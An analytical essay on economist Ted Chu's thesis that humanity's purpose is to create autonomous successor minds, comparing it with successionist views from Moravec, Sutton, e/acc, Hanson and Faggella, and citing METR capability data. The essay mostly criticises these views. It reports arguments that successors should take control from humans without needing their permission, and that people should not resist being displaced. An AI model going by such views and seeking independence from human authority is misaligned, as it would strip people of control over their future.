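# Ted Chu's Cosmic Being thesis: the claim that humanity's purpose is to create its successors

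## Ted Chu, his book and the Cosmic Being

Ted Chu, an economist, argues in *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* (2014) that humanity's purpose is to create its successors. He sees people as both an end in themselves and a means to something higher, which he calls the Cosmic Being, or CoBe. This would be an artificial or synthetic mind that continues evolution after us and takes it beyond the Earth.

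Chu grew up in a poor family in China, studied at Fudan University in Shanghai and took a doctorate in economics at Georgetown University. He became chief economist of General Motors and later of the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, one of the world's largest sovereign wealth funds, and took up philosophy as a second career. *Ted Chu on Transhumanism* (Danaylov, 2014), which introduces a podcast interview with him, says that he had a crisis of meaning at 29 and lost a book manuscript in the attacks of September 11, 2001, which he survived. According to Millennium Institute's *Ted Chu*, he founded the CoBe Institute in Michigan in 2007, seven years before his book on the Cosmic Being came out.

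The book contains little engineering. Giulio Prisco, who reviewed it for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) in 2014, found its focus to be cultural, political and religious. Chu assumes that science will keep advancing and asks what would lead people to accept a new account of their place in the universe. In a talk covered by 33rd Square's *Ted Chu on the Cosmic Goal of Humanity* (2014), he complained that the people already thinking about life after humanity lacked ideological clarity about how to get there. His remedy is what he calls the Cosmic View, an outlook that is part philosophy and part religion.

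Those people are mostly transhumanists, who hold that people may and should use technology to go beyond the biological limits of the species. The possible result is a posthuman, a being that descends from humans or is made by them but is no longer human in body or abilities. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, some transhumanists expect machine intelligence to become conscious and make biological humans obsolete, as one episode in a wider development of intelligence in the universe. Chu's view is close to theirs. His thesis is a book-length version of successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI or other posthuman minds to take humanity's place. Much of the work on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value, assumes that advanced AI should serve human values and stay under human authority. Chu's successor fits badly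 with that assumption.

### The definition

Prisco quotes Chu's one-sentence definition of the CoBe. Chu calls it "the last great invention that humans will ever need to make" and describes it as an autonomous, intelligent being that is "spontaneously adaptive", with "a will to continuously evolve" and to push outward the frontier of evolution in the universe.

"Autonomous" is best read as acting on its own account, since the sentence mentions no owner or operator. It sets no threshold for "intelligent", but if humans will need to make no further great inventions, the CoBe must be able to take over the inventing. Michael Zimmerman, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, takes Chu to mean beings that vastly surpass us. Zimmerman (2014), in *Book review*, adds that the organic body will not limit them, since Chu regards it as fragile and as the source of the craving and aggression behind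 much suffering.

"Spontaneously adaptive" means that the being adjusts to new surroundings without waiting for somebody to redesign it. For Chu, the next habitat to adapt to is the whole universe. He compares humanity to a killer whale, the master of its own habitat, which leaps out of the water and glimpses harsher places.

The will to keep evolving is the strangest part of the definition. A brilliant machine would not qualify if it settled permanently into a comfortable steady state, or if it wanted only to protect what it already was. Chu defines a CoBe more by its continuing change than by what kind of creature it is, so the definition determines very little about what one would be like after a thousand years, including its values.

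The sentence does not require a CoBe to share human values, obey anyone, keep people alive, make them happy, or be happy itself. Requiring obedience would be hard to reconcile with autonomy. Chu seems to have left out human happiness deliberately. "What we should aim for is not happiness of humankind," he said in the talk, but to justify human existence by working out our position and responsibilities in the universe.

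Chu's definition also leaves out consciousness, although writing about the book often mentions it. The description of the successors as "sentient" and "hyper-aware" is Prisco's, and the reference to new kinds of sentient beings in Foreword Reviews' *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential* comes from a blurb. In the phrase "conscious evolution", "conscious" means deliberate. The best evidence that Chu expects the successors to have experiences is his remark that evolution produced a conscious mind and artificial intelligence can accomplish at least as much. He therefore thinks engineers can achieve consciousness, but his definition does not require it. As it stands, an unconscious machine with the right drives would qualify.

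### How Cosmic Beings are to arise

Chu wants humanity to create its successors through conscious evolution, which intelligent beings steer on purpose, in place of blind natural selection. In a passage Prisco quotes, he says the best way to make new life forms and new intelligence is "to allow them to emerge through evolution, as nature does", only much faster and in greater variety, rather than designing them in detail. He calls the attitude behind this "extreme nature-worshipping", which means studying how nature works until the study turns into reverence, and then doing likewise. Because this reverence is for nature's procedure, it creates no duty to leave any particular species as it is, including our own.

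The procedure is Darwinian variation, selection and replication. For artificial minds, it would presumably mean building many different candidates at once, testing them under demanding conditions, dropping the failures and making the next round from the survivors. Chu recommends the same habit for science and culture under the name "negative pragmatism", which means finding out what does not work and getting rid of it. It is unclear how much control this leaves to people, who choose the goal and set up the contest but do not design the winner. Much of the worry about evolved AI comes from this limit on human control.

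Chu calls natural evolution "a storm of 'creative destruction'", an economist's phrase for the way new industries ruin old ones. He thinks conscious evolution has to follow the same strategy with more intensity, and he expects unintended consequences, "including calamities as well as magnificent, seemingly 'miraculous' advances".

Because Chu thinks progress comes from many experiments running side by side, he sees danger in any authority able to stop them all at once, and counts it a blessing that no world government is in prospect. He wants room for religious zealots, political fanatics and scientific cranks, because such people keep going through repeated setbacks. He borrows Mao's slogan about letting a hundred flowers bloom, an awkward choice because Mao's government punished many of those who took up the invitation. Prisco notes that Chu also fears a society that splinters or drops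 all restraint, and prefers a messy balance. Zimmerman reads the project as needing an increasingly unified humankind, with China and the United States at the center. The two readings are compatible if people can share a goal without sharing a government, though Chu is plainly more enthusiastic about variety.

The same picture of evolution makes Chu doubt the Singularity, the forecast that technological progress will accelerate until its curve is nearly vertical. In 33rd Square's *A Cosmic Vision of Our Future Evolution* (2014), he calls the idea too simple and too easy: "When you look at evolutionary history, nothing is so smooth." He thinks the future will be much harder than the optimists hope. His doubt is also based partly on economic data. The futurist Alvin Toffler had treated information technology as a "third wave" after the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Chu answered that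 computers never had effects on that scale and had only extended the industrial revolution by a few decades. He considers the posthuman wave the real third wave, and he is quite confident that it will come.

Chu names robotics, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology as the tools. According to 33rd Square, he held in 2014 that with their help we now know how to create our successors. Readers of the book pictured these successors differently. Zimmerman sees "techno-posthumans" that have left the organic body behind. Prisco sees artificial intelligences and synthetic life forms, but would rather have humans and machines blend until nobody can tell them apart. A description on Civilization Emerging's *Human Purpose And Transhuman Potential* leaves open whether we are to become new life forms or create them. San Francisco Book Review's *Human Purpose and Transhuman Potential*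 (2014) criticizes Chu for giving no detail in 525 pages on how the change will occur, and guesses at "selected human breeding".

The guess about breeding is hard to reconcile with an "invention", or with minds that outgrow the body. But Chu contributed to some of the confusion. He told his audience, "Call them transhumans or cyborgs," before giving his own preferred name, and he has mentioned genetically modified superintelligent entities alongside AI. The definition describes what a Cosmic Being does without specifying what it is made of.

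### Whether it can be done

Chu argues that CoBe is feasible because mindless evolution produced conscious minds and, now and then, an Einstein. He reasons that people working with a purpose should be able to do at least as well with artificial intelligence. Similarly, he argues that a nanotechnology lab should be able to match the living cell, an intricate protein machine that arose without a designer.

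The argument shows that matter can be arranged to think, because brains are matter, and anyone who calls artificial minds impossible in principle has to explain what is special about neurons. It does not show that people will find a suitable arrangement, or when. Evolution had billions of years and a whole planet in which to produce brains. The argument is weakest for the last part of the definition, the will to push the evolutionary frontier, because evolution has never produced an animal that wants to evolve. Animals want food, mates and safety, and their species change as a side effect. Natural selection therefore gives little reason to expect such a will to appear on its own. Zimmerman reports that Chu concedes there are no guarantees humankind can create CoBe even if it makes that a goal.

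Zimmerman predicted in 2014 that some readers would dismiss the whole idea because they thought artificial intelligence was scarcely possible. He wrote that nobody could yet say whether they were right, but that people should have a much better idea in about 25 years. Twelve years later, the case that artificial intelligence is scarcely possible has weakened.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by "time horizon": the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes in half its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5, added in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found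 that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. For that update METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. On the original plot the horizon had doubled every four months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The trend is therefore more certain than the exact horizons, and so far, on this one measure, it has been smoother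 than Chu's remarks on the Singularity would lead one to expect.

METR explains that a time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can act autonomously. People set the tasks, which are mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success. An autonomous being in Chu's sense would have to find its own problems, and models have done worse at this. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The gap may be closing, since newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar" on this work, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

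Current systems are further from being spontaneously adaptive. A model does adjust within a task, for instance when fixing one bug in a program exposes another. But each point on METR's curve is a separate model that a company trained and released. The adaptation over the years happened from one model to the next, and developers directed it.

The developers also did not use Chu's method. Reinforcement learning, which drove much of the gain in coding and mathematics, resembles Darwinian selection in that a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. But the developers decide beforehand what counts as success, and the technique works best where a computer can check the answer, whereas Chu's contest has no answer to check against.

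The nearest thing today to a will to keep evolving is AI that helps to build better AI. METR studied this inside Anthropic in the fall of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, and that much of this evidence had more than one plausible reading. Even if the estimate is accurate, it concerns how much work models do toward the next model. People at the company decide that there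 will be a next model and what it should be good at. METR measured speed and skill, which do not show whether any present system would choose to go on evolving if the choice were its own.

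## The argument that humanity exists to create its successors

Chu combines evolutionary history, economics and religion to argue for his thesis. The numbered version below reconstructs his argument in different words.

1. Evolution continues, and humanity is a passing stage in it.
2. Serving that process is a higher purpose than human happiness.
3. Humanity cannot simply stay as it is.
4. People need a goal that transcends them.

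Therefore humanity's purpose is to create the beings that will carry evolution further.

The four premises do not strictly prove the conclusion, because someone could accept them all and still choose another transcendent goal, or decide that our own descendants should continue evolution by altering themselves. At best the premises make a strong case, so much depends on how well supported each one is.

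### Whether evolution has a direction

Chu starts from the history of life on Earth. In an interview with Junges and Gallas (2014), *A fabricação de uma nova humanidade*, he says that life has grown enormously over more than 3 billion years, from single cells to civilizations that send spacecraft out of the solar system. If humans have a transcendent purpose, he says, it is to promote that growth throughout the universe.

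The Harvard paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *The Evolution of Life on the Earth*, looked at the same record and denied that progress was even a main theme of it. Life began about as simple as chemistry allows, at a lower limit that Gould called the "left wall" of complexity. It could only become more complex from there, so a more complex creature occasionally appears even if nothing favors complexity as such. *Complexity, Natural Selection and the Evolution of Life and Humans* recounts his analogy, in which a drunkard staggering at random beside the wall of a bar drifts away from it because the wall blocks him on one side. Most life stayed near the wall, and bacteria are still the most common form of life, as they were 3.5 billion years ago. Gould added that for each complex way of living there is probably a simpler one that works equally well, as parasites show. The first two studies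 to look for a trend toward complexity within particular groups, one on the vertebrae of mammals and one on the shells of ammonites, had found none. He also thought human beings were a fluke, because dinosaurs would still dominate the Earth if a large body had not struck it 65 million years ago.

Simon Conway Morris, another paleontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* reports that he compared evolution to a drop of water that gravity pulls along a predictable path to the ocean. On this view, life on Earth has a finite set of niches, and the problems they pose have a limited number of engineering solutions, so unrelated lineages keep arriving at the same ones. Biologists have found plenty of evidence for both convergence and chance. But even if Conway Morris is right, his view doesn't give Chu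 all the support he needs, because evolution may run out of new solutions if they are finite. Chu would have to answer that space poses new problems, which is roughly the point he makes with his killer whale.

A more direct reply to Gould is that selection itself pushes some lineages toward intelligence. An essay on Beliefnet (2002) uses the example of a beetle that squirts a toxic spray. Aiming the spray requires processing some information, so selection for the weapon also favored a little intelligence.

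Whether complexity tends to rise as life evolves is still an open question. In *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory*, Veit, Gascoigne and Salguero-Gómez (2025) return to a 1991 article in which Daniel McShea found almost no empirical evidence that it does. They report that the shift to empirical work he called for has not happened. They think the strategies by which organisms survive and reproduce have become more complex since the origin of life, but they do not think this increase is inevitable. Some species have gone back to short, simple lives with a single breeding season, which is an advantage when they are unlikely to survive to another. *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, which re-examined the mammalian spine, also states that it is unresolved how common long-term trends are.

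The proposal that suits Chu best is a law from Wong and colleagues, quoted in *Biological arrow of time* (2024). It states that a system's functional information will increase if many different configurations of the system undergo selection for some function. Functional information is roughly a measure of how rare the arrangements are that can do a given job. The law is close to Chu's own recipe of variation and ruthless elimination. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) also accepts that evolution tends to favor systems with more functions, because they can cope with more disturbances. But it quotes a warning from the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen that evolution does not have to follow this course. Ranking systems by complexity also gives only a partial order, so there is in general no way to determine which of two arbitrary systems is more complex. Biology therefore gives Chu no general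 scale on which his successors would count as "higher".

The history of extinction supports the modest claim that humanity is temporary. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, note that over 99 percent of all species that have ever existed are extinct. Extinction is a poor model for succession, though, because most lineages end without leaving descendants.

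Chu could give up the claim about the past, because intelligent beings steer conscious evolution and its direction does not depend on a past trend. But then he could no longer use evolution to show which direction they should choose.

### From what evolution does to what people should do

Even if evolution had a clear direction, that alone would not give us a duty to follow it. David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. The same objection applies to Chu's argument. Evolution produced the smallpox virus as well as Einstein, and nobody thinks we have a duty to spread smallpox. Opponents of successionism have made this objection under the name "Hume's fork", although philosophers usually use that name for Hume's distinction between relations of ideas and matters of fact.

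Chu often writes as if the duty followed from the facts. When he asks people to justify human existence by identifying their responsibilities in the universe, he seems to assume that those responsibilities already exist. It is also hard to see who wants the justification, since an evolutionary process, unlike a creator who made people for a purpose, cannot ask whether they have fulfilled it.

Chu could give a better reply, that people choose their purpose. Zimmerman reports that Chu takes very seriously what Nietzsche called the death of God. Nietzsche responded to it by giving a dispirited Europe a goal, the Overman, a being who would surpass humanity. On this view, people need goals to organize their lives and have to set those goals themselves. The longest chapter of Chu's book is about perspectives, including how to posit one that would justify the effort and risk of making Cosmic Beings.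 In the interview with Junges and Gallas, he grants that it is open to debate whether human existence has any purpose beyond itself. Read this way, Chu uses the history of evolution to inspire the choice, and Hume's complaint no longer applies.

Like Chu, the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner draws on Nietzsche. According to *An interview with Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, he believes Nietzsche's thinking about meaning and value gives people the best reason to be transhumanists, and he disagrees with Nick Bostrom about whether Nietzsche was an ancestor of the movement.

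This reply weakens Chu's position, because a purpose that people choose binds only those who choose it. Someone who prefers a happy humanity to a galaxy full of strange minds has made no mistake about evolution, and Chu can no longer tell them that their goal is lower. He can only try to make his own goal more attractive. He told Junges and Gallas that a posthuman world offers an aim nobler and more gratifying than human happiness. But if it matters that the aim is gratifying, he is still judging it partly by how well it satisfies human beings.

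### Meteors and bottlenecks

Even someone with no interest in cosmic purposes might want successors if humanity were likely to die out. According to Zimmerman, Chu does not consider the status quo viable, because a meteor could end self-conscious life on Earth. If such life is rare in the universe, its loss would be a cosmic tragedy.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set an upper limit on the extinction risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has thought of yet. This limit can be used to estimate the risk of waiting. They assume a constant yearly extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If μ were 0.000069, or about 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. Over a century, a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year comes to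 1 − e^(−100/14,000), or about 0.7 percent.

So waiting a hundred years carries at most about a 0.7 percent risk of human extinction from natural causes. The yearly risk is likely below 1 in 87,000, or about 0.1 percent per century. A meteor strike is a small part of this risk. Asteroids at least 5 kilometers across hit Earth about once every 6 million years, so the chance of one in any given century is about 1 in 60,000.

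Inferring safety from survival can be biased, because a species that died out early would not be here to do the calculation. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. In the simplest one, the strictest limit rises by a factor of only about 1.2. The correction is small because, in a very dangerous world, a species that survived long enough to do science would usually have got there fast and so would have a short history. The correction becomes large only if an early start on science was practically impossible, which they find implausible.

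Chu's supporters can answer that even 0.7 percent of a future spread across the universe is a great deal to lose. But building the successors badly could lose that whole future, so a century's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of building them badly by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

The calculation leaves out man-made dangers, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think are probably greater. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. Even if only one nuclear war in a thousand ended in extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times the 1 in 14,000 limit. Toby Ord, one of the three authors, has put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, counting both extinction and collapses from which civilization never recovers. Figures like these support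 Chu's view that standing still is dangerous, but they give much weaker support to his remedy, because the 2019 paper mentions artificial general intelligence as a future danger.

The risk of extinction is a reason to ensure that someone or something survives. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everybody, across all the environments people live in, and leave the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Shelters and settlements on other planets would make that less likely, and artificial minds could carry on if everybody died. A Cosmic Being might serve as a backup, provided it did not depend on power stations and chip factories that the same catastrophe would destroy. But people can create a backup and go on living, so replacing humanity needs some further argument.

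One can expect humanity to become something different without accepting that argument, as Ord does. He works on preventing extinction, and The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes him as expecting that reaching our full potential would probably transform us into something beyond present humanity. In his version, humanity itself changes rather than creating a successor.

Chu also argues from economics that humanity cannot stay as it is. "Human beings are becoming a bottleneck of economic growth," 33rd Square quotes him as saying. He told Junges and Gallas that people today have largely used up their potential for growth and increasingly stand in the way of solving problems such as aging populations and environmental damage. He counts all cultural change since *Homo sapiens* appeared as the first phase of conscious evolution, which has been far quicker than natural evolution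 but has left human nature unchanged. He thinks, for example, that selfish motives run deeper in people than moral ones, so capitalism will always need rules to protect the weak. In the next phase, enhanced humans or self-aware robots might have stronger altruistic motives and need fewer rules.

Chu acknowledges that many people think human creativity has no limit and that growth will keep depending on people, with intelligent machines as their servants. He answers them with a historical comparison. Before the Industrial Revolution, humanity was in the Malthusian trap, in which population grew faster than the food supply and war, famine and disease cut it back. People recognized the limits of the agricultural age only after industry had shown a way past them. Chu says they will likewise recognize human limits only when something better appears.

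He may be right about that, but if the limits become visible only afterward, there cannot be much evidence for them now. The comparison is also awkward because industry got people out of the Malthusian trap and they enjoyed the results, whereas it is hard to say who would escape this time if people were replaced.

Whether humans are a bottleneck also depends on what growth is for. Economists mostly want growth because it makes people better off, so for them it would be odd to complain that people are in its way. Chu can complain because he thinks growth is the purpose of life in the universe. His economic argument therefore gives little independent support to his conclusion, since it works only for readers who already share that purpose. His hope for more altruistic agents is easier to share, but his definition of the Cosmic Being does not require altruism.

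### The need for a higher goal

Chu thinks that prosperous societies are settling for too little. He borrows the "last man" from Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, a figure who is satisfied with material comforts and can no longer yearn for anything beyond himself. Although he is a former chief economist of General Motors, Chu sees the last man in the modern emphasis on maximizing utility. Zimmerman says that Chu regards material and social development as good in itself, but primarily as a means, because people would need the same freedom and initiative that make them rich to surpass themselves.

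The Cosmic View is supposed to supply the missing goal. Chu builds it from the religious traditions of what Karl Jaspers called the Axial Age, between 800 and 200 BC, especially Taoism and Biblical monotheism. He reinterprets the Bible's eternal, unchanging creator as a creative principle at work in cosmic evolution. If people are made in the image of such a God, they honor him by creating, and the most ambitious thing they could create is a mind free of their own genetic limits. According to Prisco, Chu means to combine a Western faith in cosmic creation with a more realistic view of humanity from the East. The realism, as Zimmerman explains it, is a traditional Chinese recognition of human limitations and resistance to change, which should temper the yearning to transcend. That recognition could equally be a reason not to pursue the project at all, and it is not obvious how Chu decides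 when faith should outweigh realism.

Chu's use of Nietzsche is also a problem. Zarathustra tells his listeners to remain faithful to the Earth and, Zimmerman argues, by extension to the organic body, which the Overman was to transfigure. Chu wants people to be faithful to cosmic creativity instead, and to treat the body as temporary. In the same speech Zarathustra warns against those who preach otherworldly hopes, and he might well have counted Chu among them. Zimmerman adds that close students of Nietzsche would accuse Chu of relying too heavily on the book's prologue, since Zarathustra later changes his account of the Overman. Chu takes the Overman as an inspiration and not as a literal goal, so he is free to depart from Nietzsche, but he cannot claim Nietzsche's support where he does.

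In his IEET review, Prisco himself finds the Cosmic View satisfying but fears that most people will not, because it has no God who cares about them and no afterlife. Chu acknowledges that the Deism of the American founders, who believed in a similarly remote God, never caught on with most of the population. He suggests giving the cosmic God some "human-friendly characteristics", much as astronomers add color to telescope images. Prisco thinks that Chu addresses the problem but does not solve it.

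Chu recommends countering the fear of death by making one's interests "gradually wider and more impersonal" until one's life merges into the universal whole. The passage closely follows Bertrand Russell's essay "How to Grow Old". Russell was not religious and did not propose creating a successor species, so he found this consolation without the Cosmic View.

### How strong the conclusion is

Chu puts his conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the talk that 33rd Square covered, he said that we must eventually create a new species to succeed us. He told Junges and Gallas that filling the universe with life and intelligence is our mission and the final goal of our existence. The Foreword Reviews notice is milder, describing the cosmic vision as an option that Chu offers and the purpose as including the search for happiness but going beyond it.

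Chu's considered position, that humanity is an end as well as a means, recalls Kant's rule that one must never treat a person merely as a means. But Kant was protecting each individual, while Chu is talking about the species. Someone could honor humanity as a noble product of evolution and still ask many people to endure a lot for the sake of its successors. In the interview with Junges and Gallas, Chu insists that the posthuman future is not about leaving human beings behind. He says it will free them from slavery to their genes and benefit everyone.

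Chu admits that the project is not guaranteed to succeed. According to Zimmerman, he also concedes that its promoters may be wrong to think it fits with cosmic evolution and contributes to it. Given these doubts, Chu says nobody should call the project a preordained destiny, since totalitarian movements in the twentieth century used such language to justify terrible deeds.

Chu can admit that the project might fail without weakening his argument much, since people pursue uncertain goals all the time. Admitting that he may have misread evolution is more damaging. If the reason for creating Cosmic Beings is to serve the evolution of the universe, and they might not serve it, people could make all the sacrifices and still not fulfill the purpose. He could argue instead that people choose their purpose, but he would then have to recommend Cosmic Beings for what they would be like, and he says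 little about that in his definition.

The warning against talk of destiny is good, but Chu does not always follow it. "I have long sensed that the human era is coming to a close," he writes in a passage that 33rd Square quotes, and he adds that the posthuman era is already upon us. Strictly speaking, this is a forecast that still leaves room for choice, but a reader could easily miss that.

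## Chu's successor compared with those of other writers

Chu is a successionist because he wants people to build the beings that will take over from them. In 2026, critics of successionism began to distinguish two kinds of succession. In control succession, humans stop steering the future, whether or not they go on living. In a mild version, AI systems might only do the work that bureaucracies do now, while in a strong version people no longer make the important judgments even about their own lives. In experiential succession, artificial minds replace humans as the beings whose experiences give the world its value.

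Chu's thesis involves control succession. A Cosmic Being acts independently and takes over invention from humans, so a being that needed human permission for its next step would not meet his definition. In his IEET review, Prisco describes this as passing "the baton of cosmic evolution", an image compatible with humans surviving after they give up control.

Chu is much vaguer about what happens to biological humans. He has said that a new species must eventually succeed us, but also that the posthuman future is not about leaving human beings behind. Prisco, a reviewer, writes that humanity will not be "discarded" and that "our spiritual descendants will take over", but these are not Chu's words. All of this is compatible both with people living on in comfort without any influence and with a slow decline in which they have fewer children until nobody is left. Chu's advice to find out what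 is not working and get rid of it would be alarming if a Cosmic Being applied it to us, particularly since Chu already considers humans a bottleneck.

In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres separates a "coexistence view", on which humans survive alongside posthumans, from a "replacement view". Torres argues that the first would soon turn into the second, because humans would contribute nothing and would use up resources that posthumans could put to other purposes. This argument overlooks how small a part of the galaxy the Earth is, so that even a slight fondness for humans would be enough to spare it. But Chu's definition doesn't require any fondness, and a Cosmic Being would start out on Earth, where it would need resources first.

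### Five other successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea of AIs as humanity's offspring in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as announcing that "this is the end", because our genes, after four billion years of competing with one another, "have finally outsmarted themselves". He welcomes the successors because they are "the children of our minds", and he treats their arrival more as the result of a long arms race than as a decision. They replace humanity as a whole, but individuals might still join them, since *Mind Children* imagines a robot surgeon transferring a person's mind into a computer piece by piece. Prisco also calls Chu's successors "mind children", but that isn't evidence that Chu took the idea from Moravec.

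Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a four-step argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a unified point of view about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will go on to build minds more intelligent than humans.
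4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable. The fourth step of his argument, that the most intelligent beings will gain power, is the most doubtful. The most intelligent people seldom rule, and a machine without goals would have no reason to gather power. Sutton could reply that some machines will seek power and that those are the ones that deserve attention.

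Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are separate. He classes plants, animals and people as replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. AIs are designed, and he thinks that minds able to design further minds belong to one of the four great stages of the universe. Chu, by contrast, would rather let new minds emerge through evolution than design them in detail. His method might well produce a mind that nobody understands, and Sutton values design because it involves understanding.

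Sutton says it is our choice whether to regard AIs as our offspring. Patel replied that kinship settles little, since the Nazis were human and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of them. Sutton wants any change to be voluntary, but Truthdig quotes him as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. It is hard to see how people could volunteer for something that will happen whatever they decide. In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton again called AI the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe".

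Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and the founder of Extropic, helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) start from the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter organizes itself when driven by an outside source of energy. They claim that the universe exponentially favors futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. They say life does this, intelligent life does it better, and a civilization spread across the stars would do it better still. They want to follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.

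The physics supports a weaker claim. The fluctuation theorems that Jezos and bayeslord cite compare a process with the same process run backward. In the simplest form, the forward process is e^σ times as likely as the reverse, where σ is the entropy produced, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces a lot of entropy is therefore very unlikely to reverse itself. The theorems don't show that the future producing the most entropy is the most likely one, since that also depends on which futures matter can easily reach. Even if that future were the most likely, that would not make it good. One reader replied to the notes with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

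Jezos and bayeslord value a successor for finding and using energy on an ever larger scale. They think thermodynamics favors this outcome but people can hasten or delay it. Like Chu, they distrust central control and want variety. They cite Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises in proportion to its variance in fitness, although fitness here means only success in reproducing. They say they have "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and they expect consciousness to move to other materials in order to reach the stars. They do not explain what happens to the people who stay behind.

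In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), the economist Robin Hanson argues that AIs are literally our descendants, and that fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake. He defines a person's "genes" as whatever codes for the behavior of that person and their descendants, and says that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least the last ten thousand years. On his account, people are now giving AIs tendencies toward laughter, friendship, law and markets, which AIs will pass on to the AIs they build. The argument depends heavily on his definition of genes. Someone who cares about her children usually cares about those particular children, and would not feel compensated for losing them by a machine that had inherited her tastes.

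Hanson expects new forms of life to dominate old ones in the long run, as farmers replaced foragers and industrial societies replaced farmers. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he says the rest of the world would then be at the mercy of the more capable AIs, and that the old kind of people should join the new world as best they can. He now fears a long delay, because he thinks our civilization is losing its ability to adapt. According to the interview series The Trajectory, he expects a more adaptive successor, possibly another human society, to replace the current world order. He doesn't need future minds to share his values, but he wants them to be about as content as most humans have been, or to find their lives about as meaningful, a minimum that Chu's definition doesn't include.

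Daniel Faggella, who hosts The Trajectory, asks which posthuman intelligences would deserve to steer the future. He says a "Worthy Successor" must be conscious and must have autopoiesis, a biologist's word for self-creation that he uses for the continual development of new powers and new kinds of value. He calls what he wants to expand "potentia", which Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes to mean something like "the spark of life". Shapiro understands him to be saying that people have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Faggella thinks people might handle succession badly by building an unworthy successor. His autopoiesis is close to Chu's will to keep evolving, so he is probably the nearest of the five to Chu. The main difference is that Faggella requires the successor to be conscious.

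Chu wavers on whether a posthuman era is inevitable. He forecasts one but warns against talk of destiny. The distinction matters because people who believe they cannot avoid something may stop asking whether they want it. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* lists inevitability among the framings that make human replacement easier to accept.

### Prisco's merged humanity

Prisco likes Chu's goal but thinks Chu separates present humanity too sharply from what comes next. He asks what is wrong with "just 'humanity,' evolved". He prefers a blend of humans and machines, in which synthetic biology and AI enhance people and artificial life takes in "mind grafts" from human uploads (minds copied from brains into computers). He argues that humanity would keep its identity as it evolves, as a child does when it grows up, so nobody need fear a posthuman takeover, "because the post-humans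 will be ourselves". He calls these successors "Cosmic Humans".

This would remove the conflict between humans and their successors if everybody joined, but some people would surely refuse, and they would face much the same situation as under Chu's plan. The comparison with childhood works better for small changes than for large ones. An adult usually remembers being a child and still cares about some of the same people, but a mind made from fragments of several uploads and a great deal of new software might do neither.

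Prisco has also moved partly toward Verdon's position. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), he agreed that people should align with the will of the universe and would eventually have to move to new physical substrates. He still wanted humans to settle the solar system this century, to keep the spirit of expansion alive.

### Four imagined successors

Four imagined cases show how far these views differ in practice:

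- **Enhanced humans** have edited genes and computer implants, live for centuries and still have bodies.
- **Uploads** are human minds running on computers, with their memories intact.
- **The strange AI** is conscious and enjoys its existence, but it rearranges star systems for reasons no human would recognize.
- **The unconscious AI** spreads through the galaxy, improving its own design as it goes, and experiences nothing.

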